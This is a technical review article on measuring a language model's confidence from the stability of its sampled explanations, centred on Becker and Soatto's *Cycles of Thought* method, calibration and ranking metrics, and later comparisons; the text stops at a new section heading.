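# Measuring a language model's confidence by the stability of its explanations

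## Confidence, calibration and repeated sampling

A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers have tried to give each answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Some researchers ask the model the same question several times, have it write an explanation each time, and measure how far the explanations support the same answer or make the same argument. That degree of agreement is explanation stability. An explanation here means any text in support of an answer, whether it comes before or after the answer. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, built a score on explanation stability that gives more weight to explanations that fit the question logically. Others argue that the explanations are unnecessary because the answers alone, or the model's own statement of its confidence,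 work as well or better.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The variation comes from the way models produce text. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, but the difference does not matter here.) A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_k is the logit of word k, its probability is

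p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often change. The program draws one word at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe how other temperatures affect a single step. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely word until, in the limit of zero, the model always picks it. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution until, in the limit, every word is equally likely. The words' ranking by probability never changes. For example, if three candidate words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, these become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2.

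A sample is one run of the model on a question with this randomness switched on. Each word drawn affects the choice of later words, so small early differences can grow. Even a model with a strong preference at every step will hardly ever repeat a long explanation word for word. If the most likely word had a probability of 0.95 at each of 200 steps, about one run in 30,000 would pick it every time. Most differences between samples are only in wording, but some change the argument. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), a changed argument can lead to a different answer.

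Temperature controls the variety of whole texts less reliably than that of single words. Programs apply it separately at each step, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model with two-word texts in which raising the temperature sometimes makes the texts *less* varied. In this model, one first word allows many second words, while the other almost determines the second word. Raising the temperature can make the more restrictive first word more likely, which can reduce the overall variety. They leave open whether this matters for real models.

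How often samples agree depends on the temperature. Becker and Soatto sampled explanations at 0.7. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used the temperatures recommended by the models' developers, which were 1.0 for one model and 0.6 for two others. If the three candidate words above are treated as complete one-word answers, the most likely word appears in 91% of samples at T = 0.5 and in 52% at T = 2, although the model has the same knowledge in both cases.

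Drawing only a few samples also adds noise to the confidence estimate. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time and a researcher draws five samples, that answer will appear in all five about 8% of the time and in two or fewer about 32% of the time.

### What a confidence score is for, and where to get one

People usually want a confidence score so that they can treat doubtful answers differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the same rule to cervical screening, keeping the predictions with the highest confidence and deferring the rest. A chatbot can similarly reply "I don't know". The need for a score has grown as models have moved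 from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with software tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system has to decide during the task whether to carry on, change the plan, ask or stop, so a score for the final output comes too late.

The literature mainly estimates a model's confidence in a single answer from word probabilities, the confidence the model states, or agreement across repeated samples. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares all three.

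An obvious measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, which it computes anyway. In a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter, the probability of that letter is a natural score. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks with length. One common remedy, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes out, is to take the geometric mean of the word probabilities instead. But this still measures confidence in a particular wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking for the capital of France. The model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability spreads over all of these although the content is the same.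 Many commercial services also do not reveal the probabilities.

Stated confidence avoids both problems. The researcher asks the model for a number, either along with its answer or afterwards, and treats that number as a confidence score. But the model generates the number word by word, like everything else it writes, so the researcher has to check whether it matches the model's record of right and wrong answers.

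Agreement across samples needs no access to the model's internals either. The simplest version, answer agreement, scores confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten samples give Paris, the score is 0.7. Open questions require a decision about which replies count as the same, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer before counting. Explanation stability also measures agreement across samples, but it includes the text that accompanies the answers. Every sample is a full run of the model, so these methods add computing time, especially for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

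### Ten questions, two scores

These scores can be tested for calibration and discrimination, and a score can pass either test while failing the other. Calibration is how closely scores match results. As Guo and colleagues put it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

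Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. One scoring method assigns 0.6 to every answer. Another assigns 0.95 to each correct answer and 0.90 to each wrong one.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into M bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use,

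ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the number of answers in all, acc is the share correct and conf is the average score. Lower is better. The constant score puts all ten answers in one bin with an average score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 0. With the two-valued score, each bin includes its upper edge, so the four wrong answers at 0.90 fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Their accuracy is 0 and the gap is 0.90. The six correct answers fall in the top bin, with a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, which is terrible.

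The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers scoring above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the cut-off moves through the range of scores. Del and colleagues describe the area more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of six correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The two-valued score ranks the correct answer higher in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. The constant score ties on all 24, and since a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.5.

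So the perfectly calibrated score can't help choose which answers to hand to a person, while the badly calibrated one would let a user catch every error by setting the cut-off at 0.92. Bad calibration is also easier to repair. Given enough questions with known answers, someone could notice that 0.90 always means wrong and 0.95 always means right, and relabel the scores as 0 and 1. This assumes that future questions will resemble the ones used to work out the relabelling. A constant score can't be repaired this way, because every answer would still get the same score. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) take roughly this view in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, where they argue that calibration already has many effective solutions and that ranking is the core problem.

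ECE has its own weakness, because errors within a bin can partly cancel out. In the example, raising the score of the wrong answers from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the method slightly more overconfident but lowers its ECE to 0.33, because all ten answers now share the top bin and the correct answers there partly offset the wrong ones. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a real image classifier. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, the average gap between score and accuracy was only about 2 percentage points, but the classifier was right just half the time on images with scores between 0.90 and 0.91.

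### Risk and coverage

A hospital that defers its doubtful cases wants to know how many errors remain among the cases it keeps. The risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting risk, the error rate among the answers kept, against coverage, the share of answers kept, starting with the most confident. In an example from Geifman and colleagues, an image classifier gets about 29% of all test images wrong, but only about 6% of the half on which its confidence is highest.

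The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the AURC is the average of the error rates at evenly spaced levels of coverage. For the two-valued score, the error rate is 0 while one keeps up to six answers, then rises through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, and the ten values average 0.11. The constant score does not rank the answers, so one can only drop them at random, and the expected error rate stays at 0.4 throughout.

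Lower values are therefore better in the common usage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a recent paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, follows this usage. Becker and Soatto plot accuracy instead of error, so higher values are better in their tables, and readers have to subtract their figures from 1 before comparing them with most other work.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | AURC, from error | AURC, from accuracy |
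|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 if correct, 0.90 if wrong | 0.39 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Even a perfect ranking does not reach 0 in the third column of figures or 1 in the fourth, because full coverage still includes the four errors. AURC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model, which matters when reading Becker and Soatto's tables. GPT-4 answered 92% of their physics questions and 64% of their law questions correctly, so a score drawn at random would have an AURC of about 0.92 on physics and 0.64 on law.

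AURC's sensitivity to accuracy can be useful. Ding and colleagues took a classifier with an accuracy of 95.3% and made a worse copy that misclassified 300 more of the 10,000 test images, all of them images with low confidence. AUROC improved from 0.937 to 0.981 because the extra errors were easy to rank low, while AURC got worse, as it should. AUROC figures are therefore comparable only when the underlying answers are the same. Becker and Soatto ensure this by testing every method on one fixed set of answers per model, generated at temperature 0.

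Two formulas in the paper's appendix need correcting before anyone reuses them. The printed ECE divides the number of answers in each bin by the number of bins, M, instead of the total number of answers, n. This makes no difference in the ten-question case, where both numbers are ten, but with ten bins and 250 questions it would inflate the result 25 times. The reported ECE values look as if they were computed with the standard definition, though. If the largest figure for GPT-3.5, 0.37, were inflated 25 times, the true value would be about 0.015, or nearly perfect calibration, which would be surprising in a paper motivated by the overconfidence of language models. The printed AURC multiplies each accuracy by the coverage and never divides by the number of answers, so ten correct answers out of ten would score 5.5 on a measure whose stated maximum is 1. Most likely both errors are slips in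 the write-up and the tables are sound.

### What the dispute is about

These measures can be used to test the assumption, shared by every method based on agreement, that a response is more likely to be correct if it resembles the other samples. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call this the consistency hypothesis in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*.

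Nothing in the sampling procedure guarantees that variation across samples tracks correctness. The variation follows from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and a researcher could measure it even for a question that nobody can answer. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample, each time with a newly worded and coherent explanation. A model that has learned a fact poorly may give varied answers and still give the right one more often than any other. The dispute is over how well variation tracks correctness.

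## The view that stable explanations reveal confidence

Becker and Soatto consider how plausible explanations are as well as how much they vary. They observe that the explanations a model writes most often are not necessarily the ones that best explain the question, so counting the answers they lead to can mislead. In their method, the model rates the plausibility of each explanation. They then measure how strongly each explanation points to each possible answer and average the results. The method follows the intuition that people tend to be confident in an answer when it has a likely explanation and the alternatives have none.

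### Each explanation as a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. A language model can act as one on a multiple-choice question, because the softmax gives a probability for each answer letter. Any text between the question and the answer, such as an explanation, changes these probabilities, so Becker and Soatto treat the same model with a different explanation as a different classifier.

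Suppose a model is asked what happens to the water level in a full glass when a floating ice cube melts. One explanation is that the ice displaces its own weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up in the water. Given this explanation, the model would put nearly all its probability on the level staying the same. Another explanation is that melting adds water to the glass, and given that one, the model would favour an overflow.

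Since nobody knows in advance which explanation to trust, the method averages over them. Write q for the question, e for an explanation and a for an answer. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the ways of reaching it, one for each explanation:

p(a | q) = Σ_e p(a, e | q) = Σ_e p(a | e, q) p(e | q)

The second step uses the definition of conditional probability. The chance of writing e and then answering a is the chance of writing e times the chance of answering a after it. Bayesian statisticians who are unsure which of several hypotheses is true similarly weight each hypothesis's prediction by the probability of that hypothesis.

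This formula holds for any probabilities, so whether the score tracks correctness depends on the probabilities used in it. For p(a | e, q), Becker and Soatto use the model's probabilities for the answer letters after it has read the explanation. The factor p(e | q) is harder to estimate because the number of possible explanations is infinite. The simplest choice would be to sample explanations and weight them equally. The average would then estimate how often the model gives each answer after writing an explanation. Answer agreement already estimates that quantity by counting answers, as *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out.

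Instead of equal weights, Becker and Soatto use an estimate of the probability that the question entails the explanation. They want to discount explanations such as "the answer is always (a)". This sentence might make the model very sure of its answer, but it would be a useless rule for any other question. If ρ_n is the rating of the n-th sampled explanation, its weight is

w_n = ρ_n / (ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_N)

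How often the model writes an argument still matters, because an argument it writes often appears more often among the samples. An argument's total influence is therefore proportional to its frequency multiplied by the model's rating of it. In Bayesian terms, the frequency acts as the prior probability and the rating as the likelihood.

Becker and Soatto give another justification, from transductive learning, in which one chooses a classifier for the particular question at hand instead of training it once and applying it unchanged. A good classifier would answer the new question decisively without making its answers to old ones worse. Nobody can check each explanation against everything in the training data, so they use the rating as a substitute. They hypothesize, but do not test, that a plausible explanation would do little harm to the other answers.

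### Fifteen calls to the model

The procedure for one question has five steps:

1. Sample N explanations. The prompt asks for detailed reasoning followed by an answer letter. The program keeps the reasoning and throws the letter away.
2. Show the model the question as a premise and one of the explanations as a hypothesis, and ask whether the hypothesis is correct, true or false. The probability of "true" is the rating ρ_n. Repeat for every explanation.
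3. Divide each rating by the sum of the ratings to get the weights.
4. Show the model the question again with one explanation, now presented as an argument that an expert analyst should consider. The prompt ends just before the answer letter, so the program can read off the probability of each letter. Repeat for every explanation.
5. Multiply each set of answer probabilities by the weight of its explanation and add them up.

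With N = 5, this takes 15 calls: five for the explanations, five for the ratings and five for the answer probabilities. Measuring answer agreement with five samples takes only five. The ten extra calls each produce one word, so they take less computation than the first five, but the model must reread the question and the explanation each time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that avoids most of this extra computation by adding a short request for a rating directly after the text the model has just written.

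The method also needs the probabilities of individual words. This limits its use with closed commercial models, even though Becker and Soatto cite the lack of access to such models as a reason for developing it.

Discarding the letter is meant to make the model rely on the explanation to reach an answer again. This works less well when the explanation already states the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) concludes, from experiments on models that read both images and text, that high answer probabilities after a chain of thought partly reflect commitment to what the model has written.

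The rating also probably doesn't measure entailment in the strict sense. An explanation for a medical question usually brings in facts about drugs or diseases that the question doesn't mention and so can't entail. Since the prompt asks whether the hypothesis is "correct", the model probably rates how true the explanation seems overall. The same model also wrote the explanation, so a false belief about the subject can lead it to write a bad explanation and then rate that explanation highly.

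### Three explanations for one answer

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes three explanations for the ice question, where answer A is that the water level stays the same. The first is the argument about displaced weight, the second is a vaguer claim that ice and water take up similar amounts of room, and the third is the claim that melting adds water.

| Explanation | Rating | Weight | Probability of A | Weight × probability |
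|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced weight | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Similar room | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Added water | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ratings add up to 2.0, so each weight is half the rating, and the score for A is 0.72. Weighting all three explanations equally would give 0.58. Counting only the most probable answer under each explanation would give 0.67, since A is the most probable answer under two of the three. The equal average is lower than that because it includes how strongly each explanation supports A, and the second supports it only moderately. Weighting by the ratings raises the score because the explanation about added water counts for less.

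Reading the probabilities also removes some of the random noise that comes from counting answers. If A has a probability of 0.6 after every explanation, its share of five sampled answers still varies by chance, but the average of the probabilities is always 0.6. With equal weights, this average is never noisier than the vote share from the same number of samples. The benefit shrinks as the explanations become more decisive. If each one pushes the probability of A close to 0 or 1, the average and the vote share are almost the same.

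Dividing the ratings by their sum discards their overall level, which looks like useful information. Ratings of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.03 would produce the same weights as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and so the same score of 0.72. A question for which the model rates all its explanations as implausible can therefore score as high as one for which it rates them as convincing. This is hard to reconcile with the original intuition that confidence requires a good explanation to exist.

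### The cycle in the title

The title *Cycles of Thought* comes from an interpretation in the paper's appendix. In it, the model explains an answer, then answers again given only the question and that explanation. Repeating these two steps produces a chain of answers and explanations. If an answer has only one plausible explanation, and that explanation reliably leads back to the same answer, the answer and explanation stay the same along the chain. Becker and Soatto call this a stable cycle and compare it to an expert who considers what else might follow from their beliefs.

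One can write the chance of moving from answer a to answer a′ in one round as

T(a → a′) = Σ_e p(a′ | e, q) p(e | q, a)

For example, suppose explanations of A lead back to A 95% of the time, while explanations of B, the only alternative, lead back to B only 60% of the time. A long chain would spend 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%, of its time at A, and this share could serve as a confidence score.

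The experiments test a weighted average over freely written explanations, not the cycle itself. The explanation prompt does not give the model an answer to defend, and the program reads the answer probabilities once without feeding any answer back in. Whether the cycle would work is therefore unknown. It might fail because a model asked to justify a wrong answer could write an explanation persuasive enough to make it choose that answer again. Every answer would then look stable, and the cycle would depend heavily on the plausibility ratings.

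### Results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and MedQA comes from medical exams. The other two are the professional law and conceptual physics sections of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They used up to 250 questions per set with GPT-3.5 but only 100 with GPT-4 because of the cost. They used five samples for every score that required sampling.

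They tried two prompts for the explanations, the default one described above and a chain-of-thought version with an instruction to think step by step. The main alternative is answer agreement, computed from samples that also include a chain of thought. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| | Agreement, GPT-3.5 | Default, GPT-3.5 | Step by step, GPT-3.5 | Agreement, GPT-4 | Default, GPT-4 | Step by step, GPT-4 |
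|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.734 | 0.875 | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.805 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.948 | 0.907 |
| MedQA | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| Law | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
| Physics | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.852 |

The average gain over answer agreement is small on GPT-3.5 and much larger on GPT-4. The risk-coverage results show a similar pattern. When these are converted to error rates, the GPT-4 average is 9.2% with answer agreement and 6.6% with the default explanations, compared with about 19% for a random ranking. On MedQA, GPT-4 got every question right in the half with the highest stability scores. The models' directly stated confidence did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.610 on GPT-3.5 and 0.671 on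 GPT-4.

Calibration did not improve over answer agreement. On GPT-3.5, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.189 with the default explanations, 0.176 with the step-by-step ones, and 0.150 with answer agreement. On GPT-4, all three were between 0.137 and 0.139. Becker and Soatto argue that ECE is a misleading measure because it also depends on whether future questions resemble past ones. The score is therefore best seen as a way to rank answers.

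With GPT-3.5, writing the explanation before the answer gave better results than writing it afterward on all five datasets and all three measures. Average AUROC was 0.800 rather than 0.766, and average ECE (lower is better) was 0.189 rather than 0.249. This fits the idea that an explanation is more informative when it can still change the answer.

More samples helped too, though the test covered only one, three and five explanations. Ranking on CommonsenseQA stopped improving early, while MedQA and law were still improving at five, so the main results may understate how well the method could do with more explanations. But more samples can reduce only part of the error. For answer agreement, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* splits the expected squared error of the score into a sampling part, p(1 − p)/n, and a model part, which is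 (p − 1)² for a right answer and p² for a wrong one, where p is the probability that the model gives the answer and n is the number of samples. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, the sampling part is 0.032 at five samples, while the model part is 0.64 however many samples are taken. The stability score has the same problem, because averaging over more explanations can't correct a model whose explanations mostly lead to the wrong answer.

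### How secure are the gains?

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the number of errors is often tiny. GPT-4's 92% accuracy on physics leaves about eight errors in 100 questions. Each wrong answer is then in an eighth of the pairs used to compute the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.125. The physics scores of the three methods in the table differ by only 0.012.

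The average AUROC over the five sets is steadier, with a standard error that I estimate at about 0.01 on GPT-3.5 and between 0.02 and 0.03 on GPT-4. The comparison between methods is probably a little more precise, because all the methods score the same answers. The GPT-3.5 gain of 0.013 could easily be chance. The GPT-4 gain of 0.058 is about twice the standard error, so it's more likely real than not, but I would not call it firmly established on this evidence alone.

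The claim that GPT-4 improved on every set holds only if one takes the better of the two explanation prompts each time. The default version does slightly worse than answer agreement on MedQA and physics, and the step-by-step version does worse on law. Choosing the better version after seeing the results favours the method. The two prompts also differ by 0.09 on MedQA and by 0.07 in the opposite direction on law, and both differences are larger than the average gain. Either the results are noisy or the method is very sensitive to how one asks for an explanation.

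Becker and Soatto suggest that the method helps most on complex questions, and they list its weaker results on simple ones as a limitation. The GPT-3.5 results give this some support, since the plain probability of the answer letter, with no explanation, performed best on CommonsenseQA. But on GPT-4 the default version gained 0.14 on CommonsenseQA, which has the shortest questions of the five sets, and only 0.01 on law, which has the longest. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, whose questions are fairly short.

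The GPT-4 results better fit a different pattern, in which the gains in AUROC are largest on the two datasets where the method most improves accuracy. Every score in the table rates the model's default answer, which it gives without writing an explanation first. The method can also choose its own answer, the one with the highest score, and this is often better than the default. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 85% to 91% on TruthfulQA and from 84% to 88% on CommonsenseQA. The method may therefore spot errors partly by solving the question again, more carefully, and finding that the default answer was wrong.

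That is still useful, but it changes what the result means in practice. On physics, GPT-3.5's default answers were right 57% of the time and the method's own answers 72% of the time. Anyone who had generated the explanations would use the better answers, and would then want to know which of those were wrong. The paper does not report an AUROC for the method's answers. Answer agreement gets the same benefit from its chains of thought, so it is fair to compare the method with it. It is less fair to compare the method with confidence read or stated without an explanation.

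With five samples, answer agreement (the share of samples that match the default answer) can take only six values. A strong model will often give the default answer all five times, and all those questions then tie at 1. Becker and Soatto break ties at random, so answer agreement can't rank the questions within that group. The stability score can, which is a real advantage, but another fine-grained score might do the same with less computation.

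### What the plausibility ratings add

The ratings are the most distinctive part of the method, and Becker and Soatto first support them with an experiment on TruthfulQA. They told GPT-3.5 which answer to justify, sometimes the correct one and sometimes a wrong one, and compared the explanations. They first measured how likely the wording was under the model, using the average logarithm of the word probabilities. Explanations of correct answers scored slightly higher on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that the measure was of little use. The true-or-false rating worked better because a distinct group of explanations for wrong answers received low ratings, so a nonsensical explanation can have likely wording and still be rated poorly.

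The wording of the request seems to matter a lot. Asking whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, did not separate the two groups. However, the published plots for these alternatives use questions from MMLU, while the plot for the successful rating uses TruthfulQA, so the difference could come from the questions as much as from the wording.

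The experiment also differs from how the method uses the ratings. The model in the experiment was told which answers to explain, including some it might never have chosen, whereas the method's wrong explanations are ones the model produces without being told which answer to explain. These could be much harder for the same model to recognise as wrong. The weights also depend only on differences between explanations of the same question, because dividing by the sum removes differences between questions. Ratings that were high for easy questions and low for hard ones would separate right from wrong explanations across a whole dataset but have no effect on the weights.

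The best test is to remove the ratings. Becker and Soatto did this with GPT-3.5 in an ablation, an experiment that takes out parts of a method to see what each contributes. One version weights all explanations equally but keeps the answer probabilities. Another keeps the ratings but applies them to sampled answers, as in a weighted vote. Together with ordinary answer agreement and the full method, these cover all four combinations of using or omitting the ratings and the probabilities. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the five sets.

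| Version | AUROC | AURC, from accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, equal weights (answer agreement) | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.150 |
| Votes, weighted by rating | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.186 |
| Answer probabilities, equal weights | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.169 |
| Answer probabilities, weighted by rating | 0.811 | 0.790 | 0.180 |
| The same, with the default result for law | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.189 |

The last two rows differ because of an inconsistency in the paper. In the ablation, the full method's results match those of the default prompt on four sets, but its law result matches that of the step-by-step prompt, which did better. With the default law result, the full method averages an AUROC of 0.800, slightly below the 0.805 for equal weights. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.774 on law, but it isn't clear which prompt produced that result. The ratings reduced it to 0.736 if it was the default prompt,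 or raised it to 0.792 if it was the step-by-step prompt.

Leaving law out avoids the problem. On the other four sets, the average AUROC is 0.816 with the ratings and 0.813 without them. The ratings raise it by 0.020 on MedQA and change it by 0.006 or less on each of the others. They have a larger advantage on AURC, but most of that also comes from MedQA, where AURC rises from 0.735 to 0.784. In the first two rows, adding the ratings to a vote seems to make it worse, and it does so on four of the five sets. So most of the gain on GPT-3.5 appears to come from reading answer probabilities instead of counting answers, with little detectable benefit from the ratings. The paper has no ablation for GPT-4, where the overall gain was larger, so the ratings may have mattered more there.

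Later work on weighted votes suggests that a model's ratings of its own reasoning contain only a little information. Taubenfeld and colleagues had nine models judge each of their chains of thought and answers as right or wrong, and used the probability of "right" to weight each answer in a vote. When one correct and one incorrect sample for the same question were compared, the correct one had the higher rating 62.3% of the time (chance is 50%). Weighting improved accuracy by 1.6% with five samples and by 1.1% with ten, compared with an unweighted vote. Human evaluators found more signs of poor reasoning in the samples that the models rated low.

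Better confidence ratings could save far more samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that if a model chooses the correct one of two answers 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If correct answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples would be enough.

Althoubi (2026) reports less encouraging results in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five question sets, 280 combinations in all. After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, none beat a plain majority vote. The weights changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. This doesn't really contradict the earlier study, because a gain of about 1% would be hard to detect with 83 to 500 problems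 per set and such a strict correction. Both studies measure the accuracy of the chosen answer, not the quality of a confidence score, so they are only indirect evidence about stability scores. Like the ablation, though, they suggest that self-ratings make at most a small difference.

### Comparisons since 2024

Becker and Soatto also compared their method with Think Twice Before Assure, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2024. That method has the model justify each candidate answer in turn, puts all the justifications into a single prompt, and has the model give its best guesses with a probability for each. The model compares the explanations itself, whereas Becker and Soatto's method measures the answer probabilities after each explanation separately.

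Since Li and colleagues had not released their code, Becker and Soatto wrote their own version and ran it on GPT-3.5. This version's AUROC averaged 0.666, well below the 0.800 of the default stability score, but it was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.130 against 0.189. On CommonsenseQA it ranked answers slightly less well than Li and colleagues had reported, which Becker and Soatto attributed to a different choice of questions.

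The rival method has done much better since. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested it under its later name, T3, on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Its AUROC averaged 0.858 over four newer models, the highest of all the methods tested, whereas Becker and Soatto's version had reached only 0.706 on TruthfulQA. Newer models may be better at comparing explanations, or the two implementations may differ enough to matter. T3 also chooses its own answers, which can differ from the model's ordinary ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, T3's answers were right only 66% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary answers, and extra errors can raise the AUROC if they are easy to spot. Even so, after this result we can't safely assume that the stability score would win the same comparison today.

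Wang and Zhang list 35 methods that use only a model's outputs and test 24 of them. They do not include the stability score, perhaps because it needs word probabilities. No later study seems to have used it as a baseline, whether on reasoning models or open-ended questions. The evidence for it therefore still comes from the original paper and two models released in 2023, which much stronger models have since replaced.

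Becker and Soatto leave open-ended questions to future work. Extending the method to them would require a way to list the possible answers and add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. They also note that the best explanation may be one the model never samples, and that the ratings sometimes fail to identify a bad one. They suggest using the ratings to accept or reject explanations as the model writes them, though this would make the procedure more complicated.

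Reasoning models pose a further problem because, when shown an explanation and asked for the answer, they normally write a new chain of thought first, so the answer probabilities no longer depend on the supplied explanation alone. Those probabilities may also mean something different. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same 8-billion-parameter model and found that a high probability for the answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. The stability score might avoid this problem because it averages over several explanations, whereas Althoubi measured the probability of each answer in its own sample. But the ablation suggests that the score's gains come mainly from these answer probabilities, so a similar reversal would undermine the main source of those gains.

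## The view that the content of explanations should be compared or checked

Becker and Soatto use an explanation mainly for the answer it leads to, so two samples can count as fully agreeing even if they reach the same answer by incompatible arguments. Other researchers think this discards the most useful information. Some of them compare the content of several explanations for one answer, and others check the steps of a single explanation.

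### Asking the model, or comparing its explanations

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested two ways of estimating how certain a model is of its explanations. These explanations were chains of thought or, more simply, lists of the words in the question that mattered most for the answer.

One method was to ask the model how confident it was. For a chain of thought, the prompt requested a confidence percentage for every step and for the final answer. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% over both kinds of explanation and five datasets, with little variation. For example, the model correctly solved a problem in which Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and gave 100% to each of its three steps. Like the constant score in the ten-question example, a score that is nearly always close to 100% doesn't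 help identify which explanations to distrust.

The other way was to make the explanation vary and measure how much of it survives. Tanneru and colleagues either had a model paraphrase the question in ten ways or kept the question and drew five samples at a temperature of 1. They then compared each new explanation with the original. For word lists, they counted how many of the top three words kept their position. For chains of thought a and b, with N_a and N_b steps, they used

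agreement = (steps of a with a match in b + steps of b with a match in a) / (N_a + N_b)

A step has a match if a small model trained to recognise entailment classifies it as entailing some step in the other explanation. If two of the three steps in one explanation and both steps in the other have a match, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. The order of the steps doesn't affect the agreement, and a step that contradicts the other explanation lowers it no more than one that only adds a detail.

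Tanneru and colleagues conclude that correct answers come with more stable explanations, but their significance tests support this only in part. They ran 20 tests on chains of thought, covering two models (GPT-3.5 and the older InstructGPT), five datasets of 100 questions each, and both ways of producing variation. Correct answers had more stable explanations in 14 of the tests. Only four differences were significant at the 5% level, all with InstructGPT on maths word problems. The largest of these was substantial, at one standard deviation or more. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, wrong answers had slightly more stable explanations in all four tests.

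Samples of 100 questions could easily miss a moderate effect, so the GPT-3.5 result doesn't show that there is none. The maths result has a different problem, because a changed step in arithmetic usually changes the final number, so the explanations and answers vary together. Tanneru and colleagues do not compare their score with answer agreement, which might have worked just as well.

### Explanations as graphs

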